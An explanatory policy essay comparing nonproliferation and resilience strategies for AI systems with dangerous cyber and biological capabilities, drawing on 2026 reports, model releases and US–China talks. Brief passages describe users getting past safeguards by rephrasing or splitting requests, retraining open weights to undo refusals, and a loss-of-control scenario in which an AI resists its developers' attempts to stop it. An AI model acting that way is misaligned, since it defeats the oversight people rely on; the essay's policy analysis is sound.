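# Nonproliferation and resilience as strategies for dangerous AI capabilities

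## The two strategies and the terms they use

Nonproliferation and resilience are two strategies for dealing with AI systems that can help people cause mass harm, for instance by attacking a power grid or making a pathogen. Nonproliferation aims to keep most people from getting such systems. Resilience means expecting the systems to spread and preparing society to withstand their misuse. A government can pursue both, and much of the debate is about how far to pursue each and for how long.

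In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to offer to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks of testing the model found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Using the model took little skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model in the evening for a way to run code on someone else's computer and had a complete, working attack by the next morning. The search that found the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs, cost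 under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Both people who maintain software and people who break into it want this ability. Anthropic expected it to spread soon, possibly to actors less committed to using it safely. The company gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before similar models became widely available.

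Anthropic had estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to match Mythos, but OpenAI was already close by 5 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system that had confirmed 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, and written repairs for them in a single run costing $1.2 million.

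### Weights, and why they copy so easily

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units that developers train rather than program line by line. During training, an algorithm feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or code and adjusts the strength of the connections between units when the output is wrong. Each strength is a number called a weight. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run, copy and alter the model.

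The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the resulting numbers, the model's weights, costs almost nothing because they are a computer file. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion of them. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the size of the download as 1.56 terabytes, which fits on a single external hard drive, and counted seven companies already selling access to the model. Kimi K3 was also a capable model. Moonshot's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, reported a score of 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work in a computer's command line, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and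 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it trailed Fable 5 by about ten points without tools.

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. Bengio and colleagues explain that hosting websites can delete the weights, which deters many casual users, but a determined person can still get them from anyone who kept or reposted a copy.

Running the file is harder than copying it. A model of Kimi K3's size needs a server full of specialised chips, and adapting it to a new purpose takes expertise. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, think that the added danger from the largest published models comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Their guide comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes its own models' weights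 and so may have an interest in playing down the danger. But they also note that one skilled team can remove a model's protections and republish the altered version, which people with far fewer resources can then download and use.

### Open-weight and closed models

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. (People often call such models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and code that produced them.) With a closed model, the weights stay on computers the developer controls, and users send requests and get back answers.

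The difference matters most after release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: watch how people use it, limit requests, spot unusual activity, investigate abuse, cut off a user, improve the protections, or shut the model down. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy and may not even know it exists.

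The developer of a closed model can disable it for every user, which Moonshot could not do with Kimi K3. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Fable 5 was back in public use by 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

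The developer of a closed model can also offer an ability to some people and refuse it to others. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for approved security workers, who must prove their identity and accept monitoring. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests for advanced attack techniques, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%.

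Closed models are still not fully secure. Users sometimes get forbidden answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Thieves could also steal the weights, which would leave the developer with as little control as if it had published them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. Researchers can inspect a model directly instead of taking the developer's word for what it does. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and people who speak a language that the large firms neglect can adapt a model to it. Security teams can run and modify the model themselves. A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3's developer first let vetted security partners test the model, then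 widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations.

Even companies with opposing commercial interests largely agree on the basic facts about open-weight models. Thinking Machines publishes its models' weights, and its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls release irreversible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells closed models, wrote the same month that open-weight models are very hard to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them. He also wrote that Anthropic had never sought a ban on them, and he described those without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

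### Dangerous capabilities and safeguards

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would let a person cause mass harm. Examples include Mythos Preview's ability to break into software and the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known pathogen. Misuse is deliberate harm by people using AI.

Developers can produce a dangerous capability without aiming for it. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to attack software. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. This makes it difficult to remove only the harmful part of such a skill, at least in computer security, where attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws.

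Developers can add safeguards, technical measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or allow its developer to block them. Some are built into the weights through further training that teaches the model to refuse. Others run on the developer's computers, such as filters that screen each request and answer, or systems that flag suspicious accounts. A downloaded copy of the model includes the refusal training but not the filters or monitoring systems. A user who holds the weights can also retrain the model, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid the refusals.

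They regard removing hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, as among the most durable methods now available. Even then, a user may be able to supply the missing information, for example by giving the model documents to read.

### One attack and two strategies

Nonproliferation, a term AI policy took from nuclear arms control, means preventing a dangerous capability from reaching more actors. It relies on controls on chips, weights, releases or users. A paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang states the strategy unusually clearly. It proposes tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building safeguards into the models. The policy researcher Helen Toner summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* and argues against relying on it.

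Resilience is society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from a dangerous AI capability, whoever holds it. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares it to climate adaptation, such as building flood defences and changing which crops farmers grow, which is pursued alongside cuts to emissions.

Suppose a small group wants to make a known virus and release it in a city. Nobody in the group has laboratory training, so they look for an AI model to teach them.

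Nonproliferation begins long before a group planning a biological attack asks a model for help. Controls on advanced chips limit who can train a model capable enough to help. A developer that trains one can filter dangerous biology out of the training data, protect the weights from theft, and choose not to publish them. If the group then tries the closed version, the model may refuse, a filter may catch the request, or the developer may notice the pattern of questions and close the account. These measures may end the plot without anyone outside the company having to act.

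Now suppose the group finds an open-weight model whose safeguards someone else has already removed. The group gets its instructions, and the original developer can't take them back. The group still has to make the virus, and it may need to order DNA to do so. DNA manufacturers can check each order for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. If the order gets through and the group releases the virus, disease monitoring can detect the outbreak early. Health workers can then trace contacts and isolate the sick, using protective equipment from stockpiles. Vaccines and treatments help a city recover, provided someone has stored them or built the capacity to make them quickly. Afterwards, governments can change the rules that let the attack through. Bengio and colleagues list most of these measures and sort them by whether they resist an attack, absorb it, help society recover, or help society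 adapt for the next one.

DNA screening is a form of resilience because it restricts a material and not the AI capability, though it resembles nonproliferation in that it denies something to an attacker. The check works the same way whether the buyer learned the method from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Safeguards count as nonproliferation because they are meant to keep a capability from the people who would abuse it, even when millions of others are using the same model.

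In practice the two strategies depend on each other. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public, which is nonproliferation, and used the delay to get software repaired, which is resilience. Toner favours restrictions of roughly this limited kind because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", Toner's term for the time between a dangerous capability becoming foreseeable and becoming widely available. Resilience also affects which models need restricting. Tse and colleagues would judge a release partly by how much harm the receiving society can absorb, so a model too risky to publish today might be acceptable once defences improve.

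### Misuse by people and loss of control

All of this assumes a person who wants to use AI to do harm. AI safety researchers also worry about cases with no such person. Bengio and colleagues use the term loss of control for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For example, an AI system might pursue an aim its developers never intended and resist their attempts to stop it.

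Keeping a model away from terrorists does little to prevent loss of control, which could arise inside the company that built the model before anyone else has used it. It is also unclear how well resilience would work against it. Toner argues for adaptation only to misuse, reasoning that people have long experience with new technologies putting stronger tools into the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guide because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

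The dispute over nonproliferation and resilience is mainly about misuse, and an AI system acting on its own raises different questions. People often blur these two concerns in public argument. Toner reports that those who defend nonproliferation by pointing to hackers and bioterrorists often turn out, when pressed, to be at least as worried about AI takeover, and to want only a delay of a year or two.

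Critics argue that AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm, has put too much effort into stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading and too little into measures that still work after those capabilities have spread.

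## The case for preventing spread, and the objection that prevention cannot last

The case for nonproliferation starts from terrorism, and its critics accept most of it. Toner, who rejects the conclusion, lays out an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. AI is improving at coding and scientific research, and at some point it will make mass-harm attacks much easier to carry out.
2. Some people want to carry out such attacks, and some of them will try.
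3. A single success could kill thousands or even millions of people.
4. Nobody can rely on present defences to stop these attacks.
5. The only way to manage the danger is therefore to deny most people access to models with these capabilities.

Toner thinks the first four steps are basically right and the fifth is probably wrong.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend the whole argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Their example of a willing attacker is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin with limited expertise and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They think an AI model could supply the knowledge such a group lacks, from designing a pathogen to spreading it. A pathogen also copies itself, so a small release can turn into a pandemic. They also describe an attack on infrastructure, in which someone hacks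 digital thermostats and switches them on and off every few minutes. The resulting power surges could burn out transformers that take years to replace.

They would let people share any technology that helps defenders more than attackers, even if criminals could also use it. Where a technology favours attackers but the damage stays local, they call restriction debatable. They would restrict a technology only if it favours attackers and the damage could be catastrophic. They think AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction meets that standard, because attackers have a strong advantage in both biology and infrastructure.

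### What the three pillars would require

Hendrycks and colleagues divide nonproliferation into compute security, information security and AI security. (In a separate part of the paper they propose that great powers deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects.)

Compute is processing power, and compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them away from terrorist groups and small pariah states. Anyone selling a high-end chip would need a licence that identified the chip, the buyer and any planned transfer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, with help from tamper-evident cameras, and would search satellite images for undeclared sites. Owners would have to prove that they had disposed of old chips and not resold them.

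Software built into the chips could help too. A chip can estimate its location from how long signals take to travel between it and several landmarks, so a manufacturer could make it shut down in an unauthorized country. It could also stop working without regular signed permission, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a secret cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, but they don't claim perfect security.

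Some of the technology for controlling chips is still years away. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed mechanisms and found that the ones an international treaty would most need are the least developed. A meter inside the chip that counts its calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop, on an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread widely enough. Researchers can already tell, however, from a data centre's power and network use whether it is training AI, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested this on operators who are trying to disguise their activity.

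Information security protects weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues want it to be good enough to stop well-resourced terrorists, and employees who would leak a model on principle. They don't aim to keep out a superpower's spies, because doing so could take years and they think it would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most US AI companies. Some of their measures are as simple as closing the blinds during internal presentations. Others need government help, such as changing the law to allow more thorough background checks. They also want an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

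AI security covers the safeguards on models that the public can use. Besides refusal training and filters, developers would add mechanisms that interrupt a model when its internal activity suggests weapons work. A virologist with a legitimate need could get fuller access after an identity check, and would lose that access if they abused it. Governments, which hold much of the classified knowledge about weapons, would have to test the safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing developers would work, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest presuming a developer partly liable when someone uses its model to cause great harm.

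The plan depends heavily on the ban on publishing dangerous weights, because most of the other measures don't work on a downloaded copy. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, writing that publishing such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than governments to make bioweapons.

### A target that keeps getting cheaper

Toner's objection is that the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once one developer reaches it, even though developers spend more and more to train the best model of the day. Policymakers therefore need to be clear about what they are trying to control.

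A frontier target covers the most capable AI systems of the day, whatever they can do. A government that wants to know how fast AI is advancing can use a frontier target, and it only has to watch the few organisations with enormous computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers any system that reaches a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, however cheap that ability becomes. Preventing terrorism requires a fixed-capability target, because a model that can help make smallpox is just as dangerous after a better model comes out. By then more people can afford to build one like it, so the controls have to cover more people and more chips every year.

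Toner imagines nuclear weapons working the same way, with a bomb needing less uranium and less enrichment over time. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants and large stockpiles. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

Some good support for this objection comes from Barnett (2026), an advocate of much tougher controls, who argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should preserve their ability to halt AI development. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose an ability initially takes 100,000 chips to train. Training it in the same time would take only eight of the same chips after eight or nine years at the slow rate, or a little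 over two years at the fast one. Barnett accepts that controls based on computing would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few, so governments that wanted to contain it would have to find and monitor even small clusters. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult and that preventing the training is much easier.

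This is why chip controls can hold back a rival government but fail to stop terrorists. Toner calls export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. Hendrycks and colleagues defend chip controls by citing a correlation of over 95% between the computing that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to think that controls will hold back a government trying to build the world's best model. It is a much weaker reason to think they will stop terrorists, who only need a model good enough for a particular attack. The computing required for such a model keeps falling.

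One reply is that the frontier still matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner agrees that this can partly work in some cases, and treats it as one way to use the adaptation buffer. The newer model only helps if defenders are already using it before the older one spreads.

### Where controls could lead

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan object to the political cost of nonproliferation. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's unpredictable dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by asking three questions:

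- Does it restrict people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has shown that the harm is real?
- Does it restrict people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse?
- Does it bypass the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration?

An intervention can be extraordinary without meeting all three tests, but the more it meets, the stronger its justification has to be.

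By these tests, the proposals in *Superintelligence Strategy* vary a lot. Developers would be liable for attacks they had not carried out, but only after real harm, and a legislature could pass such a law in the usual way. A ban on publishing the weights of models with virologist-level skills would be more extraordinary, because it would restrict developers before anyone had misused their models, though governments could still adopt it through an ordinary treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, and are fairly relaxed about voluntary testing before release.

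They worry more that restrictions would keep expanding. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a government determined to deny access would have to restrict open-weight models, and then public access to capable closed models too. Officials would need continuing authority over which models companies could release, and might soon be deciding what AI research people could share. The June 2026 licensing requirement that led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone was a small example of this overreach.

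Nuclear controls also took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. But governments could build them around enriched uranium, which is hard to get, and didn't have to rebuild them every few years. Kapoor and Narayanan expect other powerful digital technologies to follow AI and each to prompt new demands for controls, so that a response to one danger becomes a permanent expansion of state power over what people can build and publish.

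That isn't inevitable. One of their examples is a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who had knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan tell the story as a warning, but it also shows legislators narrowing a sweeping proposal.

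The risk of escalation is higher when a government wants to deny a capability permanently, because it has to keep choosing between widening its controls and giving up. A government that wants to hold the capability back for only a year can stop when the year is over.

### Settling for delay

Toner pressed advocates of nonproliferation and found that many would be happy with a year's delay. They want to delay open releases, stop China from stealing US frontier models, and give defenders time to adapt before attackers catch up. Toner thinks the public argument would be less bitter if they said so. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception, because Toner reads them as wanting to prevent access indefinitely.

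Controls that delay access to a dangerous model can be worth having even if some attackers get through and a single success would be a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose 100 people would attempt an attack if they had the model, and each has an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. If controls keep the model from 90 of them, the chance falls to about 10%. When those 90 people get the model, the chance goes back to 63%, unless someone has used the delay to make each attack less likely to succeed.

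### Could the United States and China agree?

Any delay will be short if a developer in another country can publish an equivalent model. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers could cooperate on preventing spread because none of them gains from arming terrorists. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. The motive was self-preservation, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same motive could lead China to keep track of its AI chips.

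Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on what their models must refuse to do, so that attackers can't pick the country with laxer rules. They could also share information about people who have tried to misuse models, and set up an emergency line for situations such as a terrorist group attacking one country and making the attack look as if it came from the other.

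The Chinese contributors support cooperation but have reservations about how to do it. Qi Haotian favours small, practical steps and opposes broad limits on the spread of capabilities because they could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. Zheng Lefeng thinks a deal between two countries can't be enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, worries about enforcement. Computers and biology laboratories don't have the large, distinctive footprint that makes ordinary arms control easier, and governments still have no system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention.

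At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a new round of AI safety talks, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* reports that the US also wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, and raised the idea of asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information.

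A second summit, in Washington in September, ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). It did produce a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which both governments confirmed in statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

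The incident channel resembles Chan's emergency line, which was probably the easiest of the three proposals to accept. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what a company may publish. An agreement on weights would be harder to reach. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that China was courting other countries with open-source AI during the September talks. A ban on publishing the most dangerous models would restrict a product China is using to win them over.

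### What better verification could add

Better ways of checking compliance might make stricter agreements possible. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 methods for checking compliance with an international agreement to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the best ways to find secret projects. The US securities regulator already rewards people who report financial crimes, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Other options include resident inspectors, like those at US nuclear power plants, and AI systems that review a company's code. Relatively few people, plausibly tens of thousands, can advance frontier AI, which would make checking easier.

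Small projects are much harder to catch. Scher cites research finding that about half of the technical innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had been developed with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The problem gets worse once AI systems can do the research themselves, because a secret project would then need chips but no human experts.

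Scher's list of measures that could help a ban last also gives Kapoor and Narayanan some support, because it includes official review of research before publication, the kind of control they predicted. Lie detectors and sting operations are on the list too, and Scher warns that governments could use some of these tools for surveillance and political repression. Scher doesn't recommend every item, though, and is trying to stop superintelligence rather than terrorists.

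Better verification would mostly help with agreements between governments. Ansari argues that chip controls don't have to be unbreakable as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is roughly how nuclear inspections work. That may deter a government that fears exposure, but not a terrorist group that has downloaded a model and is bound by no treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* similarly concludes that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections are no longer sufficient for capable models that run on local hardware.

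### Which premises survive

The claim that AI makes attacks easier is already well supported for hacking, given what untrained engineers did with Mythos Preview, but it is less certain for biology. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attacker still has to find materials, get specialised equipment and acquire skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some people will attempt such attacks.

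The claim that a single successful attack could be catastrophic is most convincing for a pathogen that spreads from person to person. Computer worms also spread by themselves, but Kapoor and Narayanan measure the damage from past worms in billions of dollars. An attack that brought down a power grid for months could be much worse, so the claim also applies to cyberattacks, though less convincingly.

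The fourth premise is true of many current defences, but it doesn't support the conclusion that denying access is the only option. Defences that would fail today might work after two years of improvement. Permanent denial also has the problem Toner describes, because the controls have to expand every year as costs fall. The premises do support temporarily restricting the most dangerous capabilities, particularly by delaying the publication of weights, since nobody can reverse it.

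To justify more than a delay, an advocate has to show that defences can't improve enough in the time available. Hendrycks and colleagues come close to saying this about pathogens and critical infrastructure, noting that many viruses still have no cure and that some infrastructure runs on software its owners can't update. If they are right, leaky and intrusive controls might still be better than the alternative while they lasted.

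## The case for preparing for spread, and the objection that defences may fail

Toner's adaptation buffer is the time defenders have to prepare, from a clear forecast of a specific dangerous capability until that capability is widely available. Toner expects the capability to spread widely whatever governments do, so the goal is to have defences working before it does.

The forecast has to be specific enough to act on. In a September 2025 interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Toner distinguished two biological dangers that people often confuse. One is a novice making a known pathogen, such as a teenager producing smallpox in a basement. The other is an expert making something much more sophisticated, often with specialised design software. A health ministry can't work out from a general warning about AI and bioweapons which of these to prepare for.

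Toner thinks the buffer for the novice case has already begun. Toner cites OpenAI's safety report on its Deep Research product, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. The first is to forecast earlier, for example by running trials that measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available resources. The second is to delay the spread a little. Developers already keep most frontier models private, and open equivalents follow months or years later. Toner considers that gap valuable and would be happy to extend it.

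The plan succeeds only if defenders can finish in time. If F is the date of the forecast, S the date when the capability is widely available, and D the time needed to build a defence and install it, the condition is:

D ≤ S − F

Suppose, for example, that electricity companies need 30 months to replace a vulnerable type of controller, and the forecast comes 24 months before attackers can exploit it. The companies would finish six months late. A forecast six months earlier would solve the problem, and so would a six-month delay in publishing the dangerous model. The companies could also solve it without lengthening the buffer, by finding a way to do the work in 24 months.

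The formula is a simplification. D starts counting down only when somebody starts work, so a forecast helps only if someone acts on it. S also varies between groups, because a well-funded group will get a capability before a lone amateur does. And a half-finished defence can still be useful, since attackers can't exploit the controllers that have already been replaced.

The condition also depends on someone making a forecast at all. In early December 2026, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple and Google, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to new forms of encryption because of recent advances in breaking the old ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in the weekly AI newsletter issue *AI #197*, took this as a sign that AI will keep gaining abilities people hadn't considered in advance.

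Defenders can still have a buffer when an ability is a surprise. If a developer discovers the ability while testing a closed model and warns people, defenders can prepare until others catch up. This is roughly what happened with Mythos Preview. If an open-weight model is the first to have the ability, the warning comes the same day the ability spreads, so there is no buffer. Mowshowitz similarly says that some of these surprises could be much worse if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead.

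### Where adaptation can act

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a method for working out which defences to build. It distinguishes capability-modifying interventions, which change what AI systems can do or who can use them, from adaptive interventions, which reduce the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of spread. A measure is adaptive if it would still help when the dangerous model was already in circulation.

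They break the path to harm into five steps. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a personalised message to trick them into giving up access to a computer system:

1. **Development.** A company trains a model that can write convincing personal emails.
2. **Diffusion.** The model becomes available to the public, including criminals.
3. **Use.** A criminal uses it to write to employees of an arms manufacturer.
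4. **Initial harm.** An employee falls for a message, and the criminal gets into confidential files.
5. **Impact.** The criminal sells the files to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

Capability-modifying interventions, such as training the model to refuse to write phishing emails, come before the first two steps. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why such training works badly against phishing. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or for fraud. Reading public profiles and picking out people to contact are also ordinary tasks. The attack becomes visible only when the criminal combines these pieces, in a separate program that the model has no access to.

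Adaptation can act before each of the last three steps. Bernardi and colleagues call the first kind avoidance, which makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The arms manufacturer could make its employees' names and contact details harder to find, and governments could make punishment more likely. The second kind, defence, makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The manufacturer could train its staff, install tools that flag suspicious messages, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files.

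The third kind, remedy, limits the damage after a successful attack. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that the buyer can't trust what it has bought. Documents rarely contain everything an engineer knows, so a government could also make it less attractive for the company's staff to work for the buyer.

None of this requires control over the model, and all of it would also help against a criminal who writes the emails by hand. But training staff to look for clumsy spelling will stop working once AI makes every fraudulent email well written. Bernardi and colleagues say they offer their examples to help people think of options, and haven't assessed how well each one would work.

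They propose a three-step cycle for this. A society identifies and forecasts risks, looks for and compares possible responses, then carries out the best ones and measures whether they worked, before starting again. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle, which is narrower than the usual meaning. Information for the first step can come from pre-release tests, usage data, incident records, and reports of planned large training runs.

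The third step is often the slowest. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Road safety is a more encouraging example. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* describes how road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, enforced speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving made cars less deadly.

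I take from this history that adaptation can work without restricting a technology, but that D can be very long.

Cars killed people a few at a time, which gave societies time to adapt. A pandemic wouldn't give them that time, and Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI could create problems, some of them irreversible, faster than institutions can respond.

A government also needs a way to tell whether its defences are ready. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of a society's vulnerability, its ability to cope with harm and its ability to adapt. These could inform the test that Tse and colleagues propose for releases, which weighs what a society can absorb against the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions in which they could use it. Such an assessment is difficult partly because societies differ in how prepared they are, but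 published weights reach all of them equally quickly. There is also little evidence to base it on, since Bengio and colleagues describe current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested.

### Many defences or a single gate

Narayanan and Kapoor base a different argument for resilience on how defences fail. They see AI as a powerful but ordinary technology whose effects will unfold over decades, like those of electricity, but they still expect shocks. Someone could steal a model's weights, a safeguard could stop working, or a hostile group could learn to train its own models. Any one of these could remove a country's protection all at once if it relies mainly on keeping AI in a few hands. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they compare this approach to a dam, which does more damage when it breaks if nobody downstream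 has prepared.

Suppose an attack has to get past five defences, each of which stops half of all attempts. If the defences work independently, about 3% of attacks succeed (0.5<sup>5</sup>). A single control that stops 97% of attacks gives about the same protection when everything is working. But if one of the five defences fails completely, the success rate rises to only about 6%, whereas if the single control fails, every attack succeeds.

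The argument is weaker when defences share a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s to warn against everyone depending on a few AI models. Defenders face the same risk. Thousands of hospitals may each have their own security team, but if they all run the same software, one newly discovered flaw can expose them all. Encryption is an even more widely shared defence, which is why the December findings caused such alarm.

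Spreading defences across many targets also works differently from putting several in front of one target. An attacker who doesn't mind which hospital they break into only has to find the least protected one. Separate defences still limit the damage, because breaking into one hospital doesn't open the others. This helps against hackers, but much less against a contagious disease, which can spread from the one place where defences failed.

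Distributed defences also need many people to do their jobs. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that this is a problem in the United States, where decades of added procedures and veto points have made it difficult for legislators to provide money and for agencies to cooperate. Restricting a few companies is easier, since the president can often do it alone. It also feels fairer to many people, because it puts the burden on the companies that created the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather fix ordinary government, but that could take longer than any adaptation buffer.

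Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups, and think that people with very different views about AI could support three of them: protecting democratic institutions such as the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up direct protections such as early warning systems. They acknowledge that the fourth group, which includes encouraging competition and open-weight models, could backfire if AI became superintelligent, because AI would then be harder to control. They therefore recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

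### Where resilience advocates disagree

Toner wants people to forecast specific dangers and use the warning to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor trust prediction much less. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says policymakers will have to respond quickly to effects nobody could foresee, without "the false comfort of prediction". A government can combine these approaches by using forecasts to choose which defences to build and general preparedness to respond faster to dangers nobody forecast.

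They also differ on urgency. Toner calls for several large, ambitious projects for each major threat and explicitly doesn't want readers to relax. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, say of society's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The 2026 essay expresses more concern, saying that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies face real risks and that governments still have a lot to do.

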